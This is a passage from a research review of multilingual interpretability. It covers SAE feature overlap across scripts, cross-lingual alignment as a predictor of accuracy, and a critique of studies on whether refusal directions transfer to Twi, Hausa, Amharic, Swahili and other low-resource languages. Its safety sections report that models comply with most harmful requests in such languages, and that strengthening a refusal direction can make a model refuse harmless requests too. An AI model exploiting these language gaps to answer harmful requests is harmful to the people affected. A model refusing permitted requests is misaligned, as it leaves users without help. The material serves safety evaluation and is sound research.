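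Karne uses "deception" as an example of this risk but did not test a deception feature. The test sentences came from news, textbooks and travel guides, and the labels mostly named ordinary topics such as tourism, diseases or musical instruments. Deception is different because it often depends on what the speaker knows, so the words alone may not reveal it. A deception feature could be more or less consistent across languages than a feature for mice.

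An auditor would probably also look at every token. The "mice" feature could have been active at the Serbian word for mice but inactive by the end of the sentence. That would count as a miss in this study but would still alert the auditor. Watching a group of related features could reduce misses further.

The practical precaution is to test a feature's label on translations and rewordings before using it to compare languages. Karne also proposes that labelling systems use strong examples from several languages, or flag features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts. Neither proposal has been tested yet, and using examples from several languages would improve a feature's description without making the feature respond to more languages.

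### Romanised text and a much larger effect of script

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the high overlap between Serbian scripts. The researchers used a standard program to convert FLORES+ sentences in languages such as Hindi, Russian and Chinese into Latin letters. They then compared the SAE features and neurons (single numbers computed inside a layer) associated with each language in its native script and in its romanised form.

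The Jaccard overlap between the two forms was typically below 0.3, and the overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero. Even removing the accent marks from romanised Hindi produced a largely different set. Shuffling the words of a sentence had less effect, and the overlap often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts.

The main reason for the difference is probably the choice of features. Verma and colleagues did not compare everything that was active on a sentence. They first calculated how often each feature was active in each language and turned these rates into shares p that add up to 1. They then calculated the entropy of the shares:

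entropy = −Σ p log p

A feature equally active in ten languages has an entropy of log 10, or about 2.3, while one active only in Hindi has an entropy of 0. They kept only the features with low entropy, which would exclude a feature for mice that works in every language. Like Andrylie and colleagues, they also required each SAE feature to be active in at least 98% of some language's sample texts, and very few topics occur that often. The remaining features are probably for common letters, word endings and other signs of a language, which change with the script.

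An invented example shows how both results can be true of the same pair of texts. Suppose each text activates 100 features, of which 10 are associated with a language or script. Changing the script replaces 8 of those 10 and 7 of the other 90. The texts still share 85 of the 115 features that appear in either text, an overlap of 0.74. Among the language-associated features, they share 2 of 18, an overlap of 0.11.

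An experiment by Verma and colleagues fits this explanation. In Llama-3.2-1B, they took the neurons they had associated with Hindi only in its native script and set each one to its average activity for English. The model often stopped writing Hindi and continued in fluent English. Doing the same to neurons associated with Hindi in both scripts had only a slight effect. The script-dependent neurons therefore help determine which language the model writes, but this doesn't show that they hold the sentence's content.

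Gurgurov and colleagues found more direct evidence that script and content are partly separable. They steered the model at every layer with the difference between the average hidden states for native-script and romanised text. The model could then answer questions written in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script, with Hindi in Latin letters, and the meaning was largely preserved.

The texts also differ in how familiar they are. Serbian Latin is an ordinary way of writing Serbian and probably the more common one online. Machine-romanised Hindi often differs from the informal spellings that people use, and romanised Chinese gives the same spelling to many words written with different characters. A model may need different features for such text because it was rare in the training data. Verma and colleagues found that their larger models could translate romanised text reasonably well, so failure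 to understand it doesn't fully explain the low overlap, but the text may still be unfamiliar.

Model size is a weaker explanation for the difference between the two studies. Verma and colleagues worked mainly with models of one to two billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but their result held at eight and nine billion. Karne found that script had the smallest effect of the three changes even in Gemma-3-1B. Some of the difference may come from which part of the model each study examined. Verma and colleagues used the output of one component within each layer, while Karne used the full hidden state.

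Verma and colleagues conclude that models process different scripts through disjoint internal spaces. That conclusion is too broad, because they compared only features and neurons chosen because they distinguish languages. Applying their selection method to the two Serbian scripts would be a useful test. If the overlap were again below 0.3, unfamiliar romanisation could not explain it, and the main explanation would very likely be the choice of features.

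## Whether internal agreement between languages predicts correct answers

Features that miss Serbian text, like those Karne found, matter for evaluation mainly if the model's answers also get worse. Is the model more likely to answer a question wrongly in Hindi when the question's hidden state is far from that of the English version?

In this literature, alignment means similarity between a model's hidden states for a text and for its translation, not alignment with human values. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Raw values are hard to interpret because most of a model's hidden states point in roughly similar directions, so even unrelated texts score high. Researchers therefore often check whether a text is closer to its translation than to other texts.

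### Alignment of whole languages

*MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) scores how closely a model's hidden states for a language align with those for English. It counts an English sentence and its translation as aligned if their hidden states are more similar to each other than either is to that of any non-matching sentence in the other language. If 80 of 100 pairs are aligned, the score is 0.8. Models tended to be more accurate on translated benchmarks in languages with higher scores.

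Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, compared 27 ways of measuring alignment in 44 languages and six models. On Belebele, a reading-comprehension benchmark with four options per question, the best measure for each model had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.97 with accuracy across languages. These are the highest of many results, and the best measure differed between models, so a researcher who picks one measure in advance should expect a lower correlation. The two highest correlations came from the two versions of Ministral 3, which did very badly on Amharic, and a single extreme language can raise a correlation considerably.

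The amount of training text could also produce this correlation. A model trained on plenty of Spanish and little Amharic would probably have better alignment and higher accuracy in Spanish than in Amharic, even if it never used the alignment to answer. Closeness to English in particular may not be what matters, because for most of the measures that Al Ali and colleagues tried on Qwen3-14B, languages well aligned with English were also well aligned with the other languages.

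Closer alignment between languages doesn't guarantee more correct answers. Kargaran and colleagues found that Llama 2 had higher alignment scores than OLMo, another open model, but the two performed about equally well in languages other than English. They attribute this to Llama 2's weaker English, since alignment with English can help a model only to the extent that its English answers are correct.

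### Alignment of single questions

Comparing questions within one language controls for the amount of training text, because the model has seen the same amount of Hindi for every Hindi question. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can you map it to English?*, made this comparison for Llama-3.1-8B, its instruction-tuned version and Aya-23-8B. They used Belebele and two tests with two options per question: XStoryCloze, where the model picks the ending of a short story, and XCOPA, which tests common-sense reasoning. For each non-English language, they took the questions a model answered correctly in English and compared those it also got right in that language with those it got wrong.

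The paper's main measure, DALI, compares a text combined with each possible answer across the two languages. In the paper's example, the text is "I am a cat" and the endings are "Meow" and "Woof", or *Miaou* and *Ouaf* in French. Suppose the matching pairs have similarities of 0.82 (Meow–*Miaou*) and 0.80 (Woof–*Ouaf*), and the mismatched pairs have 0.76 (Meow–*Ouaf*) and 0.75 (Woof–*Miaou*). The question counts as aligned because both matching pairs have higher similarities than both mismatched ones.

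With only two options, a question can easily pass by luck. A strict version of DALI therefore also requires the matching pairs to be more similar to each other than texts with different endings in the same language are. If the English texts ending in "Meow" and "Woof" have a similarity of 0.91, the question fails. A third measure, MEXA-T, ignores the options and checks whether the question's text is closer to its translation than to any other text in the test.

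The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on Belebele. Each number is the percentage of aligned questions among the successes minus the percentage among the failures, at the layer where that measure was highest. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Language | DALI | Strict DALI | MEXA-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 6.8 | 4.3 | 14.4* |
| French | 5.1 | 6.6 | 11.9* |
| Hindi | 8.3* | 0.4 | 6.8* |
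| Spanish | 7.5 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| Italian | 5.9 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Portuguese | 0.3 | −0.8 | 7.2 |
| Thai | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Across all three tests, internal alignment between languages was higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones in 30 of 33 comparisons. Only eight of the differences were statistically significant, five of them in Hindi. But chance would produce just one or two, and the other models gave similar results, so the association between alignment and correctness is probably real.

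Ravisankar and colleagues call the link between alignment and correct answers strong, but alignment would be of little use for predicting a single answer. On the Hindi stories, about 93% of the questions counted as aligned under DALI. Calculated from the sizes of the two groups, the model's failure rate was roughly 14% on the aligned questions and 20% on the others. Poor translation could account for part of the difference, since it might both lower a question's alignment and make the question harder to answer.

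### Copying English hidden states into failed questions

Ravisankar and colleagues tested whether the hidden state affects the answer by copying single hidden states between runs, as Qian and Scherrer did. They took questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in English but wrongly in translation, and copied a state from the English run into the translated run. As a control, they copied a state from an unrelated English question whose correct answer had the same letter. If the copied state encoded only which letter to answer, the control would work just as well.

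The Italian version of Belebele had 148 such failures. Copying the second-to-last token's state at layer 14 corrected 68.9% of them, 41.2 percentage points more than the control. Copying it at earlier layers did little. Copying it near the end of the model also did little, presumably because the relevant information had already reached the last token. For the last token's state, corrections rose sharply from layer 16 and reached nearly 100% at the final layer, a trivial result because the state there determines the answer.

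This is strong evidence that the middle layers contain information specific to the question, and that replacing it can repair a wrong answer. Ravisankar and colleagues go further, concluding that misalignment with English in these layers is the main cause of the errors. But the English state comes from a run that led to the right answer, and the control only rules out the answer letter as the explanation. A state from a successful run in German, or on a reworded Italian question, might work equally well. If so, the failing run's problem would be a poor representation of the question, regardless of how far it was from English.

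By the paper's counts, the model answered 624 questions correctly in Italian but got 49 of those wrong in English. For those 49, moving the Italian hidden states closer to the English ones would probably not help.

Another way to test whether alignment causes higher accuracy is to train a model for better alignment and see whether its accuracy rises. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that gains in alignment did not reliably predict gains on tasks. It studied encoders, which represent text but don't generate it, so the result may not apply to chat models. Ravisankar and colleagues cite other work in which training for alignment improved accuracy.

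### When a probe works in a new language

Researchers also look for agreement between languages by training a probe to detect a property from the model's hidden states in one language, then applying it in another. If the probe still works, the hidden states encode the property similarly in both languages, but the model may not use the information the probe detects.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, x and y, and the model labels a statement true whenever y is positive. In English, both numbers are positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The gap between true and false statements is larger in x, so a probe trained on English relies on x alone.

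| Statement | x | y | Probe's reading | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, true | 2 | 1 | true | true |
| English, false | −2 | −1 | false | false |
| Hindi, true | 2 | −1 | true | false |
| Hindi, false | −2 | −1 | false | false |

The probe classifies every Hindi statement correctly, but the model answers "false" to all of them and gets half wrong. Steering along x could not correct the model's answers, because they depend only on y.

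Real models show a less extreme version of this. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B and broke it down into SAE features. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27% of answers. Switching off the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and switching off random features changed 1%. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the best direction for reading a property also tends to differ from the best one for steering it.

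In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) compared probes and steering across 17 languages in XGLM-1.7B, a small multilingual model. The probes had to distinguish sentences with correct verb agreement from otherwise identical ones with an error, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". Rahbar trained one probe per language and tested it on each of the other 16, giving 272 ordered pairs. Accuracy fell as the grammatical distance between the two languages grew (correlation −0.66).

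However, the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic did no better than guessing even in their own language. A probe that fails in Hindi can't show whether Hindi and French share anything. Without these four languages, the correlation weakened to −0.47. But they were also among the five languages most distant from the rest, and removing extreme cases usually weakens a correlation. Rahbar therefore doesn't claim to know how much of the original pattern came from bad probes.

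The steering test used each probe's direction to strengthen the model's preference for the correct sentence. Rahbar measured that preference as the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. He compared the effect with that of random directions of the same size. A language's own direction added 6.21 on average, multiplying the odds in favour of the correct sentence by about 500. Directions from other languages added 2.85, multiplying the odds by about 17.

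Steering worked across languages and did not clearly weaken with distance. If the 272 language pairs were independent, the correlation of −0.22 would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0006). But each language appears in 32 pairs, so one unusual language can affect many of them. When Rahbar shuffled whole languages to account for this, p rose to 0.155. The test covered only 17 languages and one model, so it can't rule out a weak trend.

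On average, even the directions from the four languages whose probes failed steered other languages better than random directions did. Poor probe transfer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a shared representation it can use.

### A shared representation of negation

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, used interventions instead of trained probes. They built a negation direction in each of four languages from 150 sentence pairs, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". While a model translated a sentence, they added the direction to insert a negation or subtracted it to remove one. They counted an attempt as successful only if it reversed the translation's meaning, kept it in the right language and left the rest of its content unchanged.

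The English direction also worked on French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences. Across six models and the four languages, it inserted a negation in 48–100% of cases and removed one in 77–99%, while random directions typically had no success. The directions from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.82, so two directions can have much the same effect without being nearly identical.

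A single SAE feature chosen on English text was often enough to add or remove a negation in the output. In Gemma-3-4B, one feature worked at least 91% of the time for both tasks in all four languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen feature was active less often on Vietnamese negations and also controlled the output less reliably in Vietnamese, working 72% of the time for adding a negation and 57% for removing one.

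These experiments are better evidence that the models use a shared representation than a probe would be. But they don't show that the representation predicts accuracy, because the models translated negation almost perfectly without any intervention, so there were hardly any errors to predict.

### Correct answers with few shared features

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) gave five small models 250 school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems that it solved in all six languages with usable written reasoning. They then trained SAEs with 128 active features per token and counted how many of these 128 features two languages shared on the same problem. The ranges in the table cover the layers they tested.

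| Model | Problems kept, of 250 | Features shared |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 137 | 87–96% |
| Qwen3-4B | 202 | 13–51% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 151 | 11–62% |
| Phi-3-mini | 63 | 1–17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 4–6% |

Llama solved its 60 problems in every language with active features that were almost entirely different from one language to another, so a correct answer doesn't require much overlap. The model with the most overlap also didn't solve the most problems. The two models with the least overlap did solve the fewest, but five models that differ in training and design are too few to establish a trend.

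Gemma shared about 90% of its features between languages even when the problems were different, which also makes its high overlap less informative. Most of the shared features probably reflect the general form of a worked solution. Karne found much lower overlap in a larger Gemma model, using a different SAE and ordinary sentences, which suggests that these percentages depend heavily on the method.

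Bogdanov and Huang then tested whether shared features were interchangeable. They replaced the strengths of the shared features in one language with those from another, and checked the token that followed the reasoning. At layer 15 of Gemma, two languages shared 96.5% of their active features, yet the swap changed the most probable token in 63% of cases. At the other layers they tested, it did so in 18% to 62%. Feature strengths can therefore matter even when the same features are active. However, a changed token may only affect how the model introduces its answer, and Bogdanov and Huang did not check whether the final number was still right.

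They also trained a second set of SAEs, rewarding similar features for the same problem in different languages. This raised their measure of geometric similarity at nearly every layer, but disruption per swapped feature fell at only 39 of 78 layers. Only the SAEs had changed, so the models' answers could not have improved.

A model's answer can stay the same despite a large internal change if the change mostly affects things that the answer doesn't depend on. In the two-number model above, a true English statement has the state (2, 1). Suppose its Italian translation has the state (−3, 0.8) and its Thai translation has (2, −0.1). The Italian state is 5.0 away from the English one, but y is still positive, so the model correctly answers "true". The Thai state is only 1.1 away, but y is now negative, so the answer is wrong. The cosine similarity with English is −0.75 for Italian and 0.87 for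 Thai, so the translation that the model gets wrong would have the higher alignment score.

A feature that recurs across languages may have little effect on translation quality. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for features that were consistently active when Gemma models began translating. In Gemma 2, they found 22 that recurred in all four language combinations. Doubling one of these features raised an automatic score of translation quality by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and switching it off lowered the score in every combination. But switching off 15 of the other 21 changed the score by less than one point in all four combinations. If one of those 15 had been missing in a new language, the translations would probably have been about as good.

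### Predicting a score from internal measurements

Alignment can help identify languages in which a model is likely to do badly, which is useful when no benchmark exists, but its predictions are too rough for fine comparisons. If alignment and accuracy have a correlation of r, the typical prediction error is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of accuracy across languages. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the error is about 4.4 points at a correlation of 0.9 and 7.1 points at 0.7. Faghih and colleagues found that rewording typically changed accuracy by 5 points or less, so an alignment score could not reliably detect differences of that size.

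It is also unclear whether alignment could identify the better of two translations. A test would need two checked translations of each question in the same language, to see whether the model more often answers the better-aligned one correctly. Ravisankar and colleagues used one translation per language, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the translator's wording from the difficulty of the question.

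Results for a single feature are most useful for predicting a specific behaviour, and only after an intervention has shown that the feature affects that behaviour. For example, the weak negation feature in Llama-3.1-8B would be a good reason to test the model on Vietnamese questions that contain a negation. The effect on a benchmark score could still be small. If 5% of the questions depended on a negation and the model got an extra 20% of those wrong, its score would fall by one percentage point.

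## Literal and localised harmful requests in four African languages

The negation direction that Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues built from English sentences also worked in French, Vietnamese and Chinese. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim about refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. If this claim held for every language, safety training in English might protect speakers of languages that the training never covered.

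Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) dispute this for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They also compared literal translations of harmful requests with localised versions, so their data are evidence about both how far these languages are from English inside the model and how much localisation adds to that distance.

### What Wang and colleagues claim

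Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to put harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages: German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. A language's refusal direction is the average hidden state for harmful requests in that language minus the average for harmless ones. They computed this direction at many layers and token positions, and kept the one that most affected refusal when they intervened on it.

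The English direction changed how often models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families refused in all the other languages. Directions built from German, Chinese or Thai had similar effects in the three models where they were tested. Adding a direction, which should make a model more cautious, reduced compliance with harmful requests to nearly zero in most languages. The directions also had high cosine similarity with each other. This evidence is strong because it includes interventions as well as geometric similarity.

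The title restricts the claim to "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which a model already refuses harmful requests reliably. The term does not refer to alignment between hidden states. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 10.0% in Thai, but 82.9% in Yoruba, the only African language in the set. Adding the English direction still lowered Gemma-2-9B's compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%. A direction built from Yoruba transferred poorly in Llama and Qwen.

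Wang and colleagues also removed the harmful requests that the model was inclined to answer before they built each direction. Their result is therefore that when a model refuses in two languages, it does so in a similar way in both. They make the broader claim that this similarity does not seem to depend on how much data a language has, but concede elsewhere that it may not extend to languages with very little data.

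They attribute the failures to harmful and harmless requests forming less distinct clusters outside English. The Yoruba results don't fit this explanation well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the clusters were more distinct in Yoruba than in German (0.32 versus 0.22 on their measure of separation), yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

### How LoDNA pairs literal and localised requests

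Oppong and colleagues built their dataset, LoDNA, by extending Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a responsible model should decline or handle with care. They translated the questions with Google Translate, and native speakers corrected the grammar and meaning to produce the literal versions. Native speakers among the co-authors then rewrote these versions in the phrasing and idiom of their own communities, reviewed each other's work and settled disagreements by discussion.

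The published examples suggest that localisation meant different things for different questions. One Swahili pair differs only in the word for "fake", where an English loanword replaces the standard Swahili term. In a Hausa pair, the literal version is about American Indians, while the localised one appears to be about people from India who were born in America. Neither pair is a good test of whether a model recognises the same harm in a local form, because the first edit is an ordinary rewording and the second changes the subject.

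### Retained component and drift

The study covers Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and its main results come from the hidden state of the prompt's last token at layer 16. Each direction is again a difference between two averages:

r(English) = average(harmful English) − average(harmless English)

r(literal) = average(literal harmful) − average(harmless, same language)

r(localised) = average(localised harmful) − average(harmless, same language)

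The retained component measures how far a target-language vector extends along the English one:

retained component = [r(English) · r(literal)] / [r(English) · r(English)] × 100%

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding up the results. A value of 100% means that harmful and harmless requests are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English, and 0% means that they do not differ along it at all. If the value is negative, the harmful requests lie on the harmless side. The same formula with r(localised) gives the value for localised requests. Drift is the difference between the two dot products:

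drift = r(English) · r(literal) − r(English) · r(localised)

For Hausa in Qwen2.5, the English vector multiplied by itself gives 311.94. The literal requests give 3.03, so the retained component is 0.97%. The localised requests give −6.87, or −2.20%, and the drift is the difference between the two, 9.90. Qwen's hidden states contain much larger numbers than Mistral's, so this drift can't be compared directly with the 0.15 for Hausa in Mistral. Divided by the English value for each model, the drift is 3.2% in Qwen and 2.3% in Mistral.

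In the Hausa example, translating the requests literally removes about 99 of the 100 percentage points, and localising them removes about three more.

### A large gap from English and a small effect of localisation

The table gives the retained component at layer 16, with the literal value before the localised one.

| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
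| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

In 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model, less than 10% of the English signal remains in either the literal or the localised version. The exception is Swahili in Llama, where about 27% remains. The Swahili signal is negative in the other two models, so the language alone cannot explain the exception.

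Localisation lowered the value in ten combinations of language and model and raised it in two, Swahili in Llama and Amharic in Qwen. The largest change was 3.2 percentage points. The decline was most consistent in Hausa, at two to three points in every model, but all three models were tested on the same requests, so these are not three independent tests. Whether localisation raises or lowers the value also depends on the layer. For Swahili in Llama, the localised requests were slightly closer to the English direction at layer 16, but the literal ones were closer in later layers.

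Even the Hausa decline may come from rewording rather than culture, because localising a request also changes its wording. LoDNA has no second literal translation, like the rewordings in Karne's study, so it cannot measure how much of the change comes from wording alone.

### The choice of harmless texts

The vectors for literal and localised requests had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models represent the two versions as nearly the same concept, but both vectors were calculated by subtracting the same harmless average, which tends to raise their similarity. If the harmful requests differ from the harmless texts in some way unrelated to harm, that difference appears in both vectors.

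Suppose hidden states have two numbers. The first only distinguishes short questions from other kinds of text, and it contributes 10 to both vectors. The second tracks harm, and it is 1 for the literal requests and −1 for the localised ones. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98, even though their harm components have opposite signs.

The harmless texts came from unrelated collections. The Twi texts came from a corpus of translated sentences, and the English ones from a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts. Those in the other three languages came from versions of Aya, a collection of instructions and answers. Each vector therefore mixes harmfulness with differences in topic, format and style, and the mixture varies by language. Some of the gap between these languages and English probably comes from comparing different kinds of text.

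Drift doesn't have this problem because the harmless average appears in both of its terms and cancels. This leaves only the difference between the literal and localised requests, measured along the English direction. The small effect of localisation is therefore better measured than the large gap from English, although the English direction still depends on which harmless English texts were used to compute it.

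In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) extended the dataset of Wang and colleagues to 23 languages, including Swahili and Amharic, and tested the same versions of Llama and Qwen as Oppong and colleagues. They derived their direction from ten languages with plenty of training data. They then measured how often a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher along it than a randomly chosen harmless one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The figure was above 85% for most languages, and even the lowest figures for low-resource languages were far above chance.

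That is hard to reconcile with the negative values in the table. A retained component of −7.4% for Amharic in Llama means that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless texts, whereas Aziz and colleagues found that they usually scored higher. The two papers used different harmful requests, slightly different directions and, for Llama, different layers (10 and 16). But the conflicting results most likely come from the harmless texts, since Aziz and colleagues used the same set of harmless requests in every language. Even their result could partly reflect style, because their harmful and harmless requests came from different English sources.

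A control language, meaning one with a moderate amount of data in which the models refuse reliably, would show how much the choice of texts matters. Oppong and colleagues write that none exists for open models of this size, but Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with only about 9% of harmful requests in Polish and 10% in Thai. If the retained component for Thai, computed with an unrelated harmless corpus, were also below 10%, the low values for the African languages would be weak evidence of a safety failure.

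### Refusal in the models' answers

Oppong and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would begin its answer with one of several standard refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili *Samahani*. They did not have people or an AI judge count refusals, because they consider AI judges unreliable in these languages. The average probability was 1.05% for literal requests and 1.15% for localised ones, so localisation did not lower it overall.

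| Language | Literal | Localised |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.18% | 0.16% |
| Hausa | 3.57% | 3.95% |
| Swahili | 0.22% | 0.24% |
| Twi | 0.23% | 0.23% |

They take these figures to mean that the models fail to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases. This claim is too strong, because the figures leave out refusals worded any other way. Aziz and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whole answers and found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili and Qwen2.5-7B refused 22.9%. They used different requests, and their judge tended to count too many answers as refusals, but these problems are unlikely to explain a gap between 0.2% and 20–40%. There is also no English figure for comparison. Some Do-Not-Answer questions, such as one about suing a competitor for defamation, are mild enough that a careful answer would be fine, so the probability of an apology might be low in English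 too.

Refusal probabilities also don't closely follow the geometry of the internal features. Hausa has by far the highest refusal probability but almost no retained component. The localised Hausa requests were further from the English refusal direction than the literal ones, yet slightly more likely to produce a refusal. In Mistral, which Oppong and colleagues cite as a model where the two measures agree, localisation lowered the refusal probability from 1.00% to 0.87%. In Llama, localisation raised it from 1.83% to 2.23%, although it weakened the internal signal in three of the four languages.

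Many answers were too garbled to reveal anything about safety. Qwen replied to one Twi question in French, explaining that the question seemed to be in Wolof, and answered an Amharic one in Chinese. Mistral produced strings of Amharic letters that are not words. A model that doesn't understand a request can't be expected to refuse it. The models also split Amharic script into many small tokens, which may distort the hidden states before any judgement of harm.

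Oppong and colleagues argue that at least some failures occur even though the model understands the request. Their example is a Swahili exchange in which, according to the main text, Mistral clearly understood the request and complied in fluent Swahili. But according to the note printed with the exchange, the model failed to understand the literal version and had only a limited understanding of the localised one, so the example can support the claim only if the note is wrong.

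### Interventions in other low-resource languages

Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, because they did not steer the models. Other researchers have steered models, usually by strengthening such a direction to see whether refusals increase.

Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests in low-resource languages tend to score lower along the shared direction than those in English or German, even when they score higher than harmless ones. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. To test this, they trained a probe for harmful requests, calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, and strengthened the direction when the probe detected harm.

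| Model and language | Harmful requests refused, before | After | Harmless requests refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | 38.6% | 53.7% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Amharic | 9.8% | 32.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 22.9% | 56.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Amharic | 4.4% | 32.2% | 10.4% |

This is much better evidence than the LoDNA geometry that these models detect harm without acting on it, a view Oppong and colleagues also favour. It doesn't fully justify the title's "not representation failures", since about two-thirds of the harmful Amharic requests still got an answer. Across the low-resource languages, most of Qwen's remaining failures were requests that the probe had flagged and the model answered anyway, whereas nearly all of Gemma-2-9B's were requests that the probe had missed.

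In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026), the English direction at its strongest setting in Qwen2.5-7B raised refusals of harmful requests from 4% to 55% in Hausa and from 2% to 13% in Swahili. But the model then also refused 50% of harmless requests in Hausa and 12% in Swahili, so it had mostly become more reluctant to answer any request.

Faruna read 128 answers and found that most apparent refusals by the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models were statements that the model was unsure of the language. In Llama-3.1-70B, most of the Yoruba and Igala refusals he checked did identify the harm. This suggests that model size matters, though he labelled the answers alone. He also recorded refusals for only 11% of harmful Arabic requests in Qwen2.5-7B, while Wang and colleagues found that the same model complied with only 16.3% of theirs. The requests differed,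 but a gap that large suggests at least one of the two methods miscounts refusals in Arabic.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026), a replication study, shows that the effect of a refusal direction depends on the language used to build it. The study added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to the dataset of Wang and colleagues and tested Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Strengthening the English refusal direction lowered these rates to 1%, 41% and 43%. Directions built from Bashkir or Tajik had no reliable effect on refusal in any of the languages, including their own.

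So the English direction can affect refusal even in a language whose own harmful-minus-harmless vector is useless. If a model almost never refuses in Bashkir, the difference between its average states for harmful and harmless Bashkir requests will contain little related to refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a related separation in a multilingual reasoning model, where the direction for refusing was nearly at right angles to the one for detecting harm at every layer. The target-language vectors in LoDNA may therefore not be refusal directions. In that case, their low similarity to the English direction would not show that the English direction has no effect in Hausa or Twi.

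Ivanova's results also show the risk of relying on one layer. At layer 30, where she extracted the English direction, the Bashkir vector was almost at right angles to it (cosine similarity of about −0.01). The similarity peaked at about layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. Oppong and colleagues report their retained components for layer 16 in all three models, so they could have missed a similar peak at another layer. However, Ivanova tested only one model, and she checked the machine translations through her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without being a native speaker of any of the three languages.

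*Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looks for shared neurons instead of a shared direction. It found that fewer than 0.3% of neurons in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B matter for refusal both in English and in another language. Interfering with these neurons affected refusal in the other languages far more than interfering with randomly chosen ones. The models also tended to be safer in languages that shared more of these neurons with English. The other languages were Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Nepali and Afrikaans. Afrikaans, the only one from Africa, is closely related to Dutch.

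### Whether the two papers conflict

The findings of Wang and colleagues and of Oppong and colleagues are mostly compatible. The two studies share only English, and Wang and colleagues limit their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, a group that probably doesn't include the four African languages. The refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues measured in Llama and Qwen support this for Swahili and Amharic. The pattern was already known to be weaker in Yoruba, a language in which models rarely refuse.

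The papers conflict only in their broader claims. Wang and colleagues suggest that the amount of data in a language doesn't matter, but results for Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik contradict this. Oppong and colleagues present their results as strong evidence against a representation of harm shared across languages, at least for the four they studied. For Swahili and Amharic, the results of Aziz and colleagues suggest the opposite. The question remains open for Twi, which has no comparable intervention, and for Hausa, which has only Faruna's.

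Even a direction fully shared across languages would not make a model equally safe in all of them, because a request also has to move the hidden state far enough along that direction. Oppong and colleagues cite *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) as support for universality, but that study found that safety training in English alone was not enough to make models safe in other languages. It covered 12 European languages, most of which have far more training data than Twi or Hausa.

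## Cultural answers with and without a stated country

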